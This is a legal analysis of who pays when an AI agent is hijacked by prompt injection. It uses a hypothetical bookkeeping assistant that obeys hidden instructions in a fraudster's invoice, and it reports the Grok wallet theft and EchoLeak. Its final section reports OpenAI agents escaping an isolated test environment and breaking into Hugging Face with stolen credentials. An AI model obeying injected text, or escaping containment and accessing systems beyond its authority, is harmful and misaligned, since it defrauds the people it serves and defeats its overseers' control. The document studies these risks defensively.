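Bankr restored a stricter block and offered account holders more controls, including a switch that stops its agent from acting on replies on X. It attributed the theft to an injection that made Grok issue the order, and said that it held no keys to the wallet, which belonged to whoever controlled Grok's account. But BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr had created the wallet automatically and that Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered it. It seems that nobody was doing the deployer's job of deciding what the wallet could do.

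Neither company is reported to have paid for the loss. About 80% of the funds came back, and the remaining 20% stayed in dispute. A group representing the token's holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr promised to reimburse affected users in full after an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets in another theft that month.

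## Reading the contracts and insurance policies

The bookkeeping firm accepted the developer's standard terms long before the fraudster sent the invoice. Suppose those terms cap the developer's liability at one year's fees, which for this firm is $24,000, or 4.8% of the clients' $500,000 loss. Who bears the rest of the loss depends on whether the cap is enforceable, whom it binds, and which insurer, if any, will pay.

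### What developers promise their customers

Developers generally make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, the user decides what access and authority to give an agent, must supervise it as closely as the possible consequences require, and is responsible for any transaction it makes. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes auto browse, which lets the Gemini model operate the Chrome browser, as experimental and makes the user responsible for Gemini's actions. Google also warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission.

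Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to judge, before using outputs, whether they suit the customer's purpose and whether a human should review them. A tool call is a model output, so this clause seems to make the firm responsible for the unreviewed $300,000 payment.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product, and an indemnity is a promise to pay if a third party sues. The business indemnities from OpenAI and Anthropic cover intellectual property claims, such as a photographer's claim that the model copied a picture. Google Cloud describes its generative AI indemnities as cover for "third-party IP claims" and lists the services they apply to. None of these indemnities would pay the bookkeeping firm's clients. The table also includes the consumer terms in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. ConductAtlas,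 a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) that the January 1, 2026 version kept the same exceptions to the cap.

| Terms | Warranty | Cap on the developer's liability | Indemnity for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Intellectual property claims only |
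| OpenAI, consumer | None, and no promise that content will be secure | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anthropic, business | None on performance | 12 months' fees, even for negligence, except for indemnities | Intellectual property claims only |
| Anthropic, consumer | None, with security expressly disclaimed | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Google Cloud, business | No implied warranties | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims only |

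If the liability caps hold, someone who pays $20 a month and loses their savings to a hijacked agent could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

Microsoft's terms have followed a similar pattern. Its Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in 2023, protects business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, so it would not have helped a victim of EchoLeak. The standard Microsoft Customer Agreement has capped liability for a subscription at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident. The consumer agreement has capped it at one month's fee, or $10 for a free service, which is lower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's limit.

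The bookkeeping firm might recover nothing, not even the $24,000. Anthropic's cap comes with an exclusion of "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach. The developer would argue that the exclusion covers the money the firm owes its clients.

A developer may also owe less if the product is labeled a beta or preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta services at the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement excludes liability for them entirely. If the assistant relied on a preview feature to call the payment service, the developer's $24,000 liability could fall to $1,000 or zero. New agent features often start as previews, so a deployer can easily build on one without noticing how much protection it has given up.

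An investigator needs the terms that applied on the day of the attack, which may not be the current ones. Anthropic, for example, can change its business terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. The firm should also be cautious about cancelling its account, because it could lose evidence. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law or another agreement requires it to keep the data. That content could include the prompts that prove the attack.

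### The indemnity the customer gives

Customers also give indemnities, which can be worth much more than the ones they receive. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against any third-party claim related to the customer's inputs "or other data provided by Customer" and pay any resulting judgment, and the cap does not apply to this obligation.

In the bookkeeping case, the assistant put the fraudster's invoice into the prompt. If the developer used the same wording and the clients sued it, the developer could argue that their claim relates to data the firm provided. If that argument succeeded, the firm would owe the whole $500,000 plus the developer's legal costs, while the developer's liability to the firm would stay at $24,000 or less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Google Cloud's both have a similar uncapped indemnity for claims related to the customer's content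 or applications.

The firm has decent answers. It did not write the invoice or know what was in it, and a clause about a customer's data was more likely meant for customers who upload material they have no right to use. Courts often read an ambiguous clause against the company that drafted it, but Anthropic's terms remove that advantage by treating neither side as the drafter. The firm could also rely on the exclusions for the developer's own violations of law and breach of contract. In California, whose law governs Anthropic's contracts with US customers, courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's active negligence unless the clause clearly requires it. A deployer with any bargaining power should still ask for an exception covering attacks by outsiders before it signs.

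### Where shared responsibility stops fitting

Cloud companies have long divided security between themselves and their customers under the "shared responsibility model". In Amazon's version, the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and basic software. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning the customer's own data, accounts and settings. The customer is therefore responsible if it leaves a folder of medical records open to the public, while the provider is responsible if a burglar steals its disks.

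The division works because each side can inspect and repair its own part. It also fits part of the bookkeeping case, since only the firm could decide which accounts the assistant could pay. But the firm could not examine the model's weights, retrain it or find out why it followed the instructions in the invoice. It could only test the model from outside, switch to another one or give it fewer permissions. The developer could do more, but nobody yet knows how to repair this flaw completely. The contracts leave the customer with the risk from a model it cannot inspect or repair.

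Developers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that sells access to a model for $2,000 a month may not know that a customer has connected it to bank accounts holding millions. Without a cap, it would have to charge every customer for the risks taken by a few. But the cap depends on fees, which are only loosely related to risk. A firm that uses the model heavily to draft newsletters might have a cap of $200,000, while one that uses it a few times a day to move large sums might have a cap of $500.

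Some of the duties customers accept are also hard to perform. OpenAI warns users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it. The bookkeeping firm presumably trusted its email service, and that trust was justified, because the attack came from a stranger's email and not from the service itself. Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is sensible for a draft letter, but it is not much use after a payment has been sent.

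### What a contract cannot do

The clients never accepted the developer's terms, so the $24,000 cap does not bind them. If they have legal grounds to sue the developer directly, they can claim the full $500,000. They presumably signed a contract with the bookkeeping firm, and that contract may have its own cap. If the firm limited its liability to a year of bookkeeping fees, the clients have another reason to pursue the developer.

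The firm would have to take a dispute over Anthropic's terms to a single private arbitrator in San Francisco, and OpenAI's agreements require arbitration too. The clients can go to court because they didn't sign these contracts. Public rulings on what the contracts mean after a prompt injection may therefore be rare, and the law may develop mainly through cases like the clients'.

Contracts also cannot remove every liability between the parties themselves. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code voids clauses that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied that section to clauses that cap damages for wilful injury as well as clauses that exclude them.

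It is less certain whether a liability cap would limit claims for gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. OpenAI's cap makes an exception for it, and Anthropic's does not. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that an agreement to release a party from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. That case concerned a disabled child who drowned at a summer camp, and a judge might be less protective of a business that agreed to cap the financial losses it could recover.

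Consumers have more protection. In the European Union, unfair standard terms do not bind them, and OpenAI uses separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Both companies acknowledge in their consumer terms that some places do not allow certain disclaimers or limits. The bookkeeping firm's clients are businesses, so most of these rules would not help them.

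Anthropic has warned investors that its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) first reported the warning, which appeared in a prospectus for the company's stock market debut. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* quotes this wording and reports that the company also considered it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they can legally bind the organisation that deployed the agent.

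This warning is weak evidence that the caps are invalid. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page public filing from October. But the warning makes it harder for a developer to present its cap as settling who pays.

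Regulators have not settled the matter either. Free Press Journal reports that in September the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen. That question fits indirect injection fairly well, but his suggestion about liability does not resolve it, because the instruction comes from neither the developer nor the user.

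### When a safety claim becomes a promise

A developer that disclaims all warranties in its contract may still advertise how well its model resists prompt injection. Under the sales law of most US states, a seller's statement of fact can become an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". A general disclaimer cannot cancel that warranty. But this law covers goods, and courts disagree about how far to apply it to software accessed over the internet. Many contracts also include a clause that makes the written terms the entire agreement, so it is harder for a customer to rely on a blog post or a sales call.

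Vague praise does not count as a promise. OpenAI claims that Astra is much more robust than its predecessor, a comparison that one successful attack would not disprove. Google is similarly careful about its browser agent. It calls indirect injection an "open challenge" and says its defences make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm", which would remain true even if some attackers succeeded.

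Published attack success rates are more specific, but they describe results on a test. If Anthropic reports that 0.1% of single attempts succeeded on a named benchmark, a successful attack on a customer does not prove the figure false. The customer would need to show that Anthropic misreported the test or hid results that would have changed the customer's decision. Hiding results would be difficult to show, because Anthropic published much worse coding results in the same document. By contrast, a salesperson who told the bookkeeping firm that the model "blocks every hidden instruction in an invoice" would have made a false factual claim about the product.

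OpenAI's business agreement gives deployers another basis for a claim, because it warrants that the service will materially conform to its documentation. A statement in a technical guide that a certain setting prevents an agent from contacting unapproved websites might therefore be enforceable. Whether a system card counts as documentation depends on how the contract defines the word. Deployers who care about a particular figure or safeguard are safer having it written into the contract.

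How much the firm could recover also depends on the kind of claim. A broken warranty is a breach of contract, so the $24,000 cap would normally apply. Misrepresentation is a claim that a false statement persuaded someone to enter the contract. If the developer knew the statement was false, the claim is for fraud, which a cap cannot limit under California law. If the developer made an honest mistake, the cap may well still apply. Either way, the firm must prove that it relied on the statement, which will be hard if nobody there read the safety claims before choosing the model.

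### Which insurance policy would pay

The two losses in the bookkeeping case probably fall under different policies. Cyber insurance usually covers the cost of responding to a data breach and claims by people whose data leaked, so the firm would look there first to recover the $200,000. The stolen $300,000 is more likely to fall under crime insurance, or a crime section inside the cyber policy. The firm would need to check that this coverage includes clients' money, since some policies protect only the policyholder's own money.

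Crime policies often divide payment fraud cover into two types. "Computer fraud" cover applies when a thief uses a computer to move the money. "Social engineering" cover applies when a thief deceives an employee into sending it, and often has a sub-limit (a lower maximum within the policy), commonly $100,000 or $250,000.

US courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers payments that employees were tricked into making. In *Apache v. Great American Insurance* (2016), criminals used a phone call and an email to persuade staff to change a supplier's bank details, and a federal appeals court ruled that the loss was not covered. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), employees sent money in response to emails that appeared to come from the company's president, and another appeals court ruled that the loss was covered.

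The bookkeeping case doesn't fit either kind of cover neatly. The insurer could reject a social engineering claim because nobody deceived an employee, and a computer fraud claim because the assistant paid with a valid credential. The firm's best reply is that hostile text entered its computer system and caused a transfer that no person decided to make, which looks more like hacking than the fraud in *Apache* did. The lack of a human check therefore helps the firm's insurance claim, though it is awkward for the firm in other respects.

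Suppose the cyber insurer pays the $200,000 for the leaked records, and the crime insurer treats the payment as social engineering, which has a $100,000 sub-limit. The clients would still be missing $200,000. If the developer paid the full $24,000 allowed under its cap, the firm would have to cover the remaining $176,000 itself. An insurer that has paid can normally take over the firm's claim against the developer, but the cap still applies.

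Professional liability insurance, which covers clients' claims that a firm did its work carelessly, might fill the gap, but the growing number of AI exclusions is a concern. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many US insurers use, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. This matters less to the bookkeeping firm, because general liability policies were never a good source of cover for stolen money or leaked data. An exclusion that W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted in 2025 is a bigger concern for the firm, because it applies to professional liability and to almost any use of AI.

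The firm's answers on its insurance application can also put its coverage at risk. Insurers commonly ask whether a business telephones suppliers to confirm new bank details. If the firm answered yes because its employees did, and then gave the work to an assistant that did not, the insurer may refuse to pay. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a second check when logging in. The parties agreed to cancel the policy.

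Some insurers now sell cover written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than expected. Such a policy may be more useful for a chatbot whose answers deteriorate than for a prompt injection, because a model with a known 0.1% attack success rate that fails once has performed as expected. A deployer worried about injection should look for wording that names the attack and covers payments an agent makes without an employee's involvement.

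### Why insurers fear one attack on many customers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the bookkeeper, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $500,000 to a prompt injection, it should expect ten losses a year, or $5 million in total. It therefore needs about $5,000 a year from each firm, before its own costs and profit. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $10 million in fewer than one year in 500.

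But if all the firms use the same model and a single attack works against every one of them, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. The average is still $5 million a year, but it would take a century of premiums to cover the bad year, and that year could come first. The insurer therefore has to hold far more capital or buy expensive reinsurance, and many insurers would prefer to exclude the risk or cap their total payments for a single event.

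Real losses would fall between these extremes, because the firms give their assistants different instructions and powers. Insuring customers of different developers would help less than an insurer might hope, because the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed against one company's model usually worked on two other companies' models as well. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses, since a developer can replace the model behind thousands of policies overnight. But a developer that finds a repair can also protect all of those customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

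An insurer can limit its worst-case loss more reliably through what deployers permit their assistants to do than through which model they choose. If all 1,000 firms had the $10,000 payment limit and the block on emailing records, an attack that succeeded against every assistant would cost about $10 million instead of $500 million. An insurer could plan for that loss, so it has good reason to ask about payment limits before it asks which model a firm uses.

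## Testing each party for negligence

The clients never signed the developer's terms, and insurance may leave part of their $500,000 unpaid, so they would probably sue both companies for negligence. They would have to prove that each company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. If they can't prove all four against a company, their claim against it fails, even if it was careless. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, notes that US states vary in how they state and apply these requirements.

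Few AI cases have reached the courts, and lawyers argue mostly from older cases about thieves, hackers and deceived employees. For English law, they can also consult *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential. Its main conclusion is that English law's existing rules can deal with AI.

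### Whose act was the payment?

The bookkeeping firm might argue that the assistant, not the firm, made the payment. Air Canada tried this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline accepted claims for a bereavement discount after the flight. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the airline's description of the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

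Schneier also describes a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Both rulings concern false statements, and neither involved an attacker. They do not bind judges in California or London, but they make it very unlikely that the firm could successfully deny that its assistant's actions were its own. Attributing those actions to the firm doesn't make it negligent, since a careful firm's assistant can also pay the wrong person.

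Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents like the deployer's human agents. English law does not seem to go that far. It makes an employer vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer took every care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UKJT sees no vicarious liability for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. If a human bookkeeper had carelessly paid the fraudster, the clients would only have to prove that carelessness. Because the assistant paid, they have to show that a person was careless, for example in deciding to let it pay new accounts unchecked.

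However, a party that owes a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI system even if the party was not negligent. A bookkeeping firm probably owes no such duty, since the usual examples concern physical safety.

A U.S. court may also attribute a system's acts to its supplier. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, which could make Workday liable.

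#### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

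AB 316 has an even narrower effect in a prompt injection case, because neither the developer nor the firm needs to claim that the assistant acted by itself. Each can blame the fraudster and the other company, and the statute allows both arguments. Yao points out that the statute also does not specify how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user.

### Who owed the clients a duty of care?

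The firm almost certainly owed its clients a duty of care, because it was a professional that had taken charge of their money and records. Using software to do the work does not change that. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists what the UKJT expects of professionals who use AI. They should investigate a system before relying on it, understand it well enough to use it for clients, and keep confidential information out of systems that don't protect it. The UKJT also considers a failure to oversee the system's outputs likely to be negligent. The firm let the assistant send $300,000 without anyone checking the payment, which would probably be negligent on its own.

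The developer's position is better. In California, everyone is generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as a California Legislature analysis of AB 316 restates, but courts apply a much narrower rule to financial losses. In England, the UKJT thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee.

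That reasoning suits a developer whose customer has used a chat model in an odd way, but it suits a developer of agents less well. If the developer advertised its model for accounting work and tested it against hostile invoices, it could hardly claim not to have foreseen an assistant that pays bills. The duty might then depend on the developer's marketing and test reports, so the clients' lawyers should ask for both.

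A company that builds a finished product for one kind of work is more exposed to liability. If the firm had bought its assistant from an accounting software company, that company would have known exactly what the assistant was for. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to their customers while the model's developer refuses to share the risk.

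The UKJT adds that a software company may be more likely to owe a duty if it has already released updates to address risks of harm. This could discourage updates. A&O Shearman thinks companies still have a stronger reason to release them, because withholding a repair makes both the loss and a finding of carelessness more likely.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. This criticism applies only partly to the bookkeeping firm, which could not repair the model but was better placed than anyone to stop a payment to an unknown account.

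### What reasonable care requires when nobody can prevent every attack

No amount of care would have made the model immune to prompt injection, so the developer is not careless merely because its model followed the fraudster's instructions. The clients could still accuse the developer of leaving out a defence that other companies were using, or of failing to warn its customers about the weakness.

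The firm can't use the same excuse so easily. Bush and Gray advise companies to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a compromised tool "can access, disclose, or do". The security organisation OWASP had already named prompt injection the top risk for language model applications in its 2025 list. A firm that knows its assistant may follow an attacker's instructions, but still gives it unchecked access to clients' money, has accepted a risk it could have reduced. The stronger the evidence that developers cannot solve the problem, the harder it is for a deployer to justify relying on the model alone.

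*Clorox v. Cognizant*, a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, is a comparable case involving human workers. Cognizant ran the help desk for Clorox, which makes cleaning products. Clorox alleges that in 2023 a hacker phoned the help desk, posed as an employee, and got new passwords without having to prove their identity. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it only for limited help desk work, and blames Clorox's poor security.

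The help desk worker in Clorox's account is a confused deputy, like the bookkeeping assistant. Nobody expects a company to hire only people who can't be fooled. Clorox complains that the desk skipped an identity check that would have stopped even a convincing caller. The bookkeeping clients can make the same complaint about the missing check on the fraudster's account. Cognizant's reply resembles what a developer would say about its limited role.

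The comparison helps the firm less on one point. A company that tells its staff to check every caller can reasonably expect most of them to do it, but it cannot reasonably expect the same from a model with an instruction in its prompt. A firm that relied on such an instruction when its payment service could have enforced the rule would therefore not have done enough.

#### Common practice is only a starting point

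If the firm finds that most small bookkeepers set up their assistants in the same way, that would help its case but not decide it, because a common practice can still be unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses the same distinction between reasonable and common practice to argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. Bush and Gray say that regulators and insurers increasingly treat one such standard, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, as the baseline for reasonable AI governance.

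Bush and Gray also describe a precaution that is especially suited to this attack. Software can compare the text a person would see on a page with the text a machine extracts from the file, and flag anything that appears only in the extracted text. This would have flagged the white-on-white instruction in the invoice. Hidden text has innocent uses, such as making scanned documents searchable, so they recommend human review of flagged files instead of automatic rejection. The comparison would not catch a false claim in plain view, but the clients only have to show that it would have stopped this invoice.

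A company's own documents can also count against it. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may cite internal AI policies as evidence of the care a company should have taken. If the firm's handbook required a telephone call to confirm every new account, and nobody applied that rule to the assistant, the clients would hardly need an AI expert to show what care the firm should have taken.

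### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare the burden of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

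Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a 2% chance each year of losing the full $500,000 to a prompt injection. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. The developer could add a detector, and the firm could add checks on the accounts the assistant pays and the addresses it emails.

| | Neither precaution | Developer's detector only | Firm's checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
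| Yearly chance of the loss | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expected yearly loss | $10,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $0 | $7,500 | $9,000 |

The detector costs $1,000 and prevents $7,500 of expected loss, while the checks cost $4,000 and prevent $9,000. Omitting either precaution, considered alone, fails the negligence test, and neither party can excuse its omission by pointing to the other's. A separate calculation is needed to determine whether the second precaution is still worth buying once the first is in place.

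The 2% yearly chance is the least certain number. The model could follow the instructions in 10% of hostile invoices while the firm receives one every five years, or in 0.1% while the firm receives 20 a year. The detector removes three quarters of the risk, so it is worth $1,000 if the yearly chance is above about 0.27%. The firm's checks remove nine tenths, so they are worth $4,000 if it is above about 0.89%. The case against the developer would therefore still hold if the 2% estimate were seven times too high, while the case against the firm would hold if it were twice too high but not three times.

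A firm with a very resistant model and few hostile invoices could reasonably argue that it did not need the checks. They would prevent only $90 of expected loss a year if the attack success rate were 0.1% and one such invoice arrived every five years. But that success rate may come from a test that does not match the firm's work. The checks also stop ordinary invoice fraud, which involves no hidden text. If they prevent another $4,000 in losses from that fraud, they cover their cost even without any prompt injection.

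The formula raises a different difficulty for the developer, because a $1,000 detector would be wasted on a customer whose assistant cannot move money or data. False alarms that delay honest invoices add to the cost. A reasonable developer might therefore offer the detector as an option and say clearly who needs it. If the firm then declined it, the missing detector would look more like the firm's omission.

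US judges and scholars use the formula mainly to explain decisions, while judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. English courts weigh similar factors, including the likelihood and seriousness of the harm and the cost of avoiding it, without doing the calculation. Although no court would have figures as neat as these, the estimates are still worth making, because an omission that looks careless over a wide range of them is hard to defend.

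### When the fraudster's crime breaks the chain

Both companies will argue that the fraudster caused the loss, and courts often accept such arguments. A deliberate crime by an independent person can break the chain of causation, which means that an earlier careless act no longer counts as a legal cause, even though the loss would not have happened without it.

Someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for its misuse by a bad actor, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The UKJT compares AI developers to knife manufacturers, which know that criminals may misuse their products but are not generally liable for stabbings. It makes exceptions where the AI was "obviously dangerous" or where the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for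 an exception to apply.

For autonomous acts, by contrast, the UKJT thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

A prompt injection has features of both. A criminal set out to misuse the assistant, but the assistant then selected the tools and made the payment with no human involved. The knife comparison fits a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware better than it fits the bookkeeping case, where the fraudster never had possession of the assistant. The firm was using the assistant for its proper purpose, which required it to read letters from strangers, and the assistant failed at that job. Even if a court treated the attack as misuse, the firm had the power to prevent it and would probably fall within the second exception.

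Older cases support this. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery while he was out. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what a locked door should prevent. The US *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, has a similar rule. If the likelihood of a third party's act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime.

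The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reached the same result for hackers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen employees' personal data from UPMC, a healthcare company, and used it to claim fraudulent tax refunds. The court held that the crime did not remove UPMC's duty, because UPMC had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate protection, which made a theft foreseeable.

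Payment checks exist because people send false invoices, so the fraudster's crime will give the firm little defence. The same reasoning applies in principle to the developer, since detectors exist because people plant hostile text. But the developer is further from the loss, and English judges would have to decide how far the UKJT's caution about general-purpose systems protects it. A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife can.

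#### How precisely a company must foresee the attack

Yao observes that neither a developer nor a user can predict every step an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty but thinks it does little to divide the fault. For prompt injection, the duty is fairly easy to establish. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact details, such as the wording or colour of the injected text. A payment to a fraudster is the obvious harm from an assistant that reads strangers' invoices and pays bills.

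Foreseeability does limit liability. Suppose a burglar bought the leaked records, learned from them that one client kept valuable stock in an unguarded warehouse, and emptied it a year later. The leak would have contributed to the burglary, but the firm could reasonably argue that the burglary was too remote from the risk that made its conduct careless.

#### Gaps in the evidence

The clients also have to prove that proper care would have prevented the loss, which is easier for the firm's checks than for the detector. A&O Shearman explains that English courts can draw inferences in the clients' favour if the defendant's failure to keep information caused the uncertainty. The UKJT also thinks replays with and without a safeguard may help.

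When several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, English law may accept proof that each "materially contributed to the damage". The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI. The bookkeeping clients should not need it against the firm, because a payment check would by itself have prevented the $300,000 loss. The rule might matter more in a chain of several agents, where each company's system made a small mistake.

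### The limit on purely financial losses

The clients lost money but suffered no injury and no damage to their buildings or equipment. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence because one careless act can cost a great many people money, and judges worry about liability with no clear limit.

In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The main exception is a special relationship between the parties. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court allowed a restaurant to sue a builder for business it lost because of the builder's delays, although the two had no contract. The factors the court considered included how far the work was meant to affect the restaurant and how foreseeable its loss was. English courts usually ask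 whether the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, a test that goes back to *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964).

The firm fits these exceptions well because its clients entrusted it with their money and accounts, although its contract with them might still limit what they can recover. The developer is a poor fit because it sold access to a model, never dealt with the clients, and may not have known that they existed. To bring the developer within the exceptions, the clients would need something more, such as evidence that it helped to design the payment assistant or promised the people whose money the assistant would handle that it was safe.

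The clients have some hope in Pennsylvania because of *Dittman*, where the court held that the limit on financial losses does not block a claim for breach of a duty that exists independently of any contract. But the claimants in that case were UPMC's employees, who had given the company their data as a condition of their jobs. The clients had no such connection with the developer.

In England, a negligence claim over the leaked records might fail. In *Warren v. DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim over a hack, partly because data protection law already covered the retailer's duty to keep the data secure. The clients might have to rely on that law to recover some of the $200,000.

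The developer could therefore omit a $1,000 detector that would have prevented $7,500 of expected loss and still not be liable to the clients in negligence. Even if it had been careless, it would have owed them no duty of care. The firm would then be the main defendant, and the contract may cap its claim against the developer at $24,000.

If the firm sues the developer in negligence, any contributory negligence by the firm will reduce its damages according to its share of the responsibility. The UKJT thinks this is more likely to matter in a commercial setting. It gives the examples of a user who ignores the supplier's warnings or does not step in when errors first appear. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) relays another example, of a driver who follows an AI system's route across soft tidal sands despite knowing the danger. The clients did nothing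 comparable, since they neither chose the assistant nor saw the invoice.

### What the Hugging Face lawsuits could settle

Two lawsuits against OpenAI will test some of these ideas, though neither involves an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

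Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. It relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. LASST wants a court order against further hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

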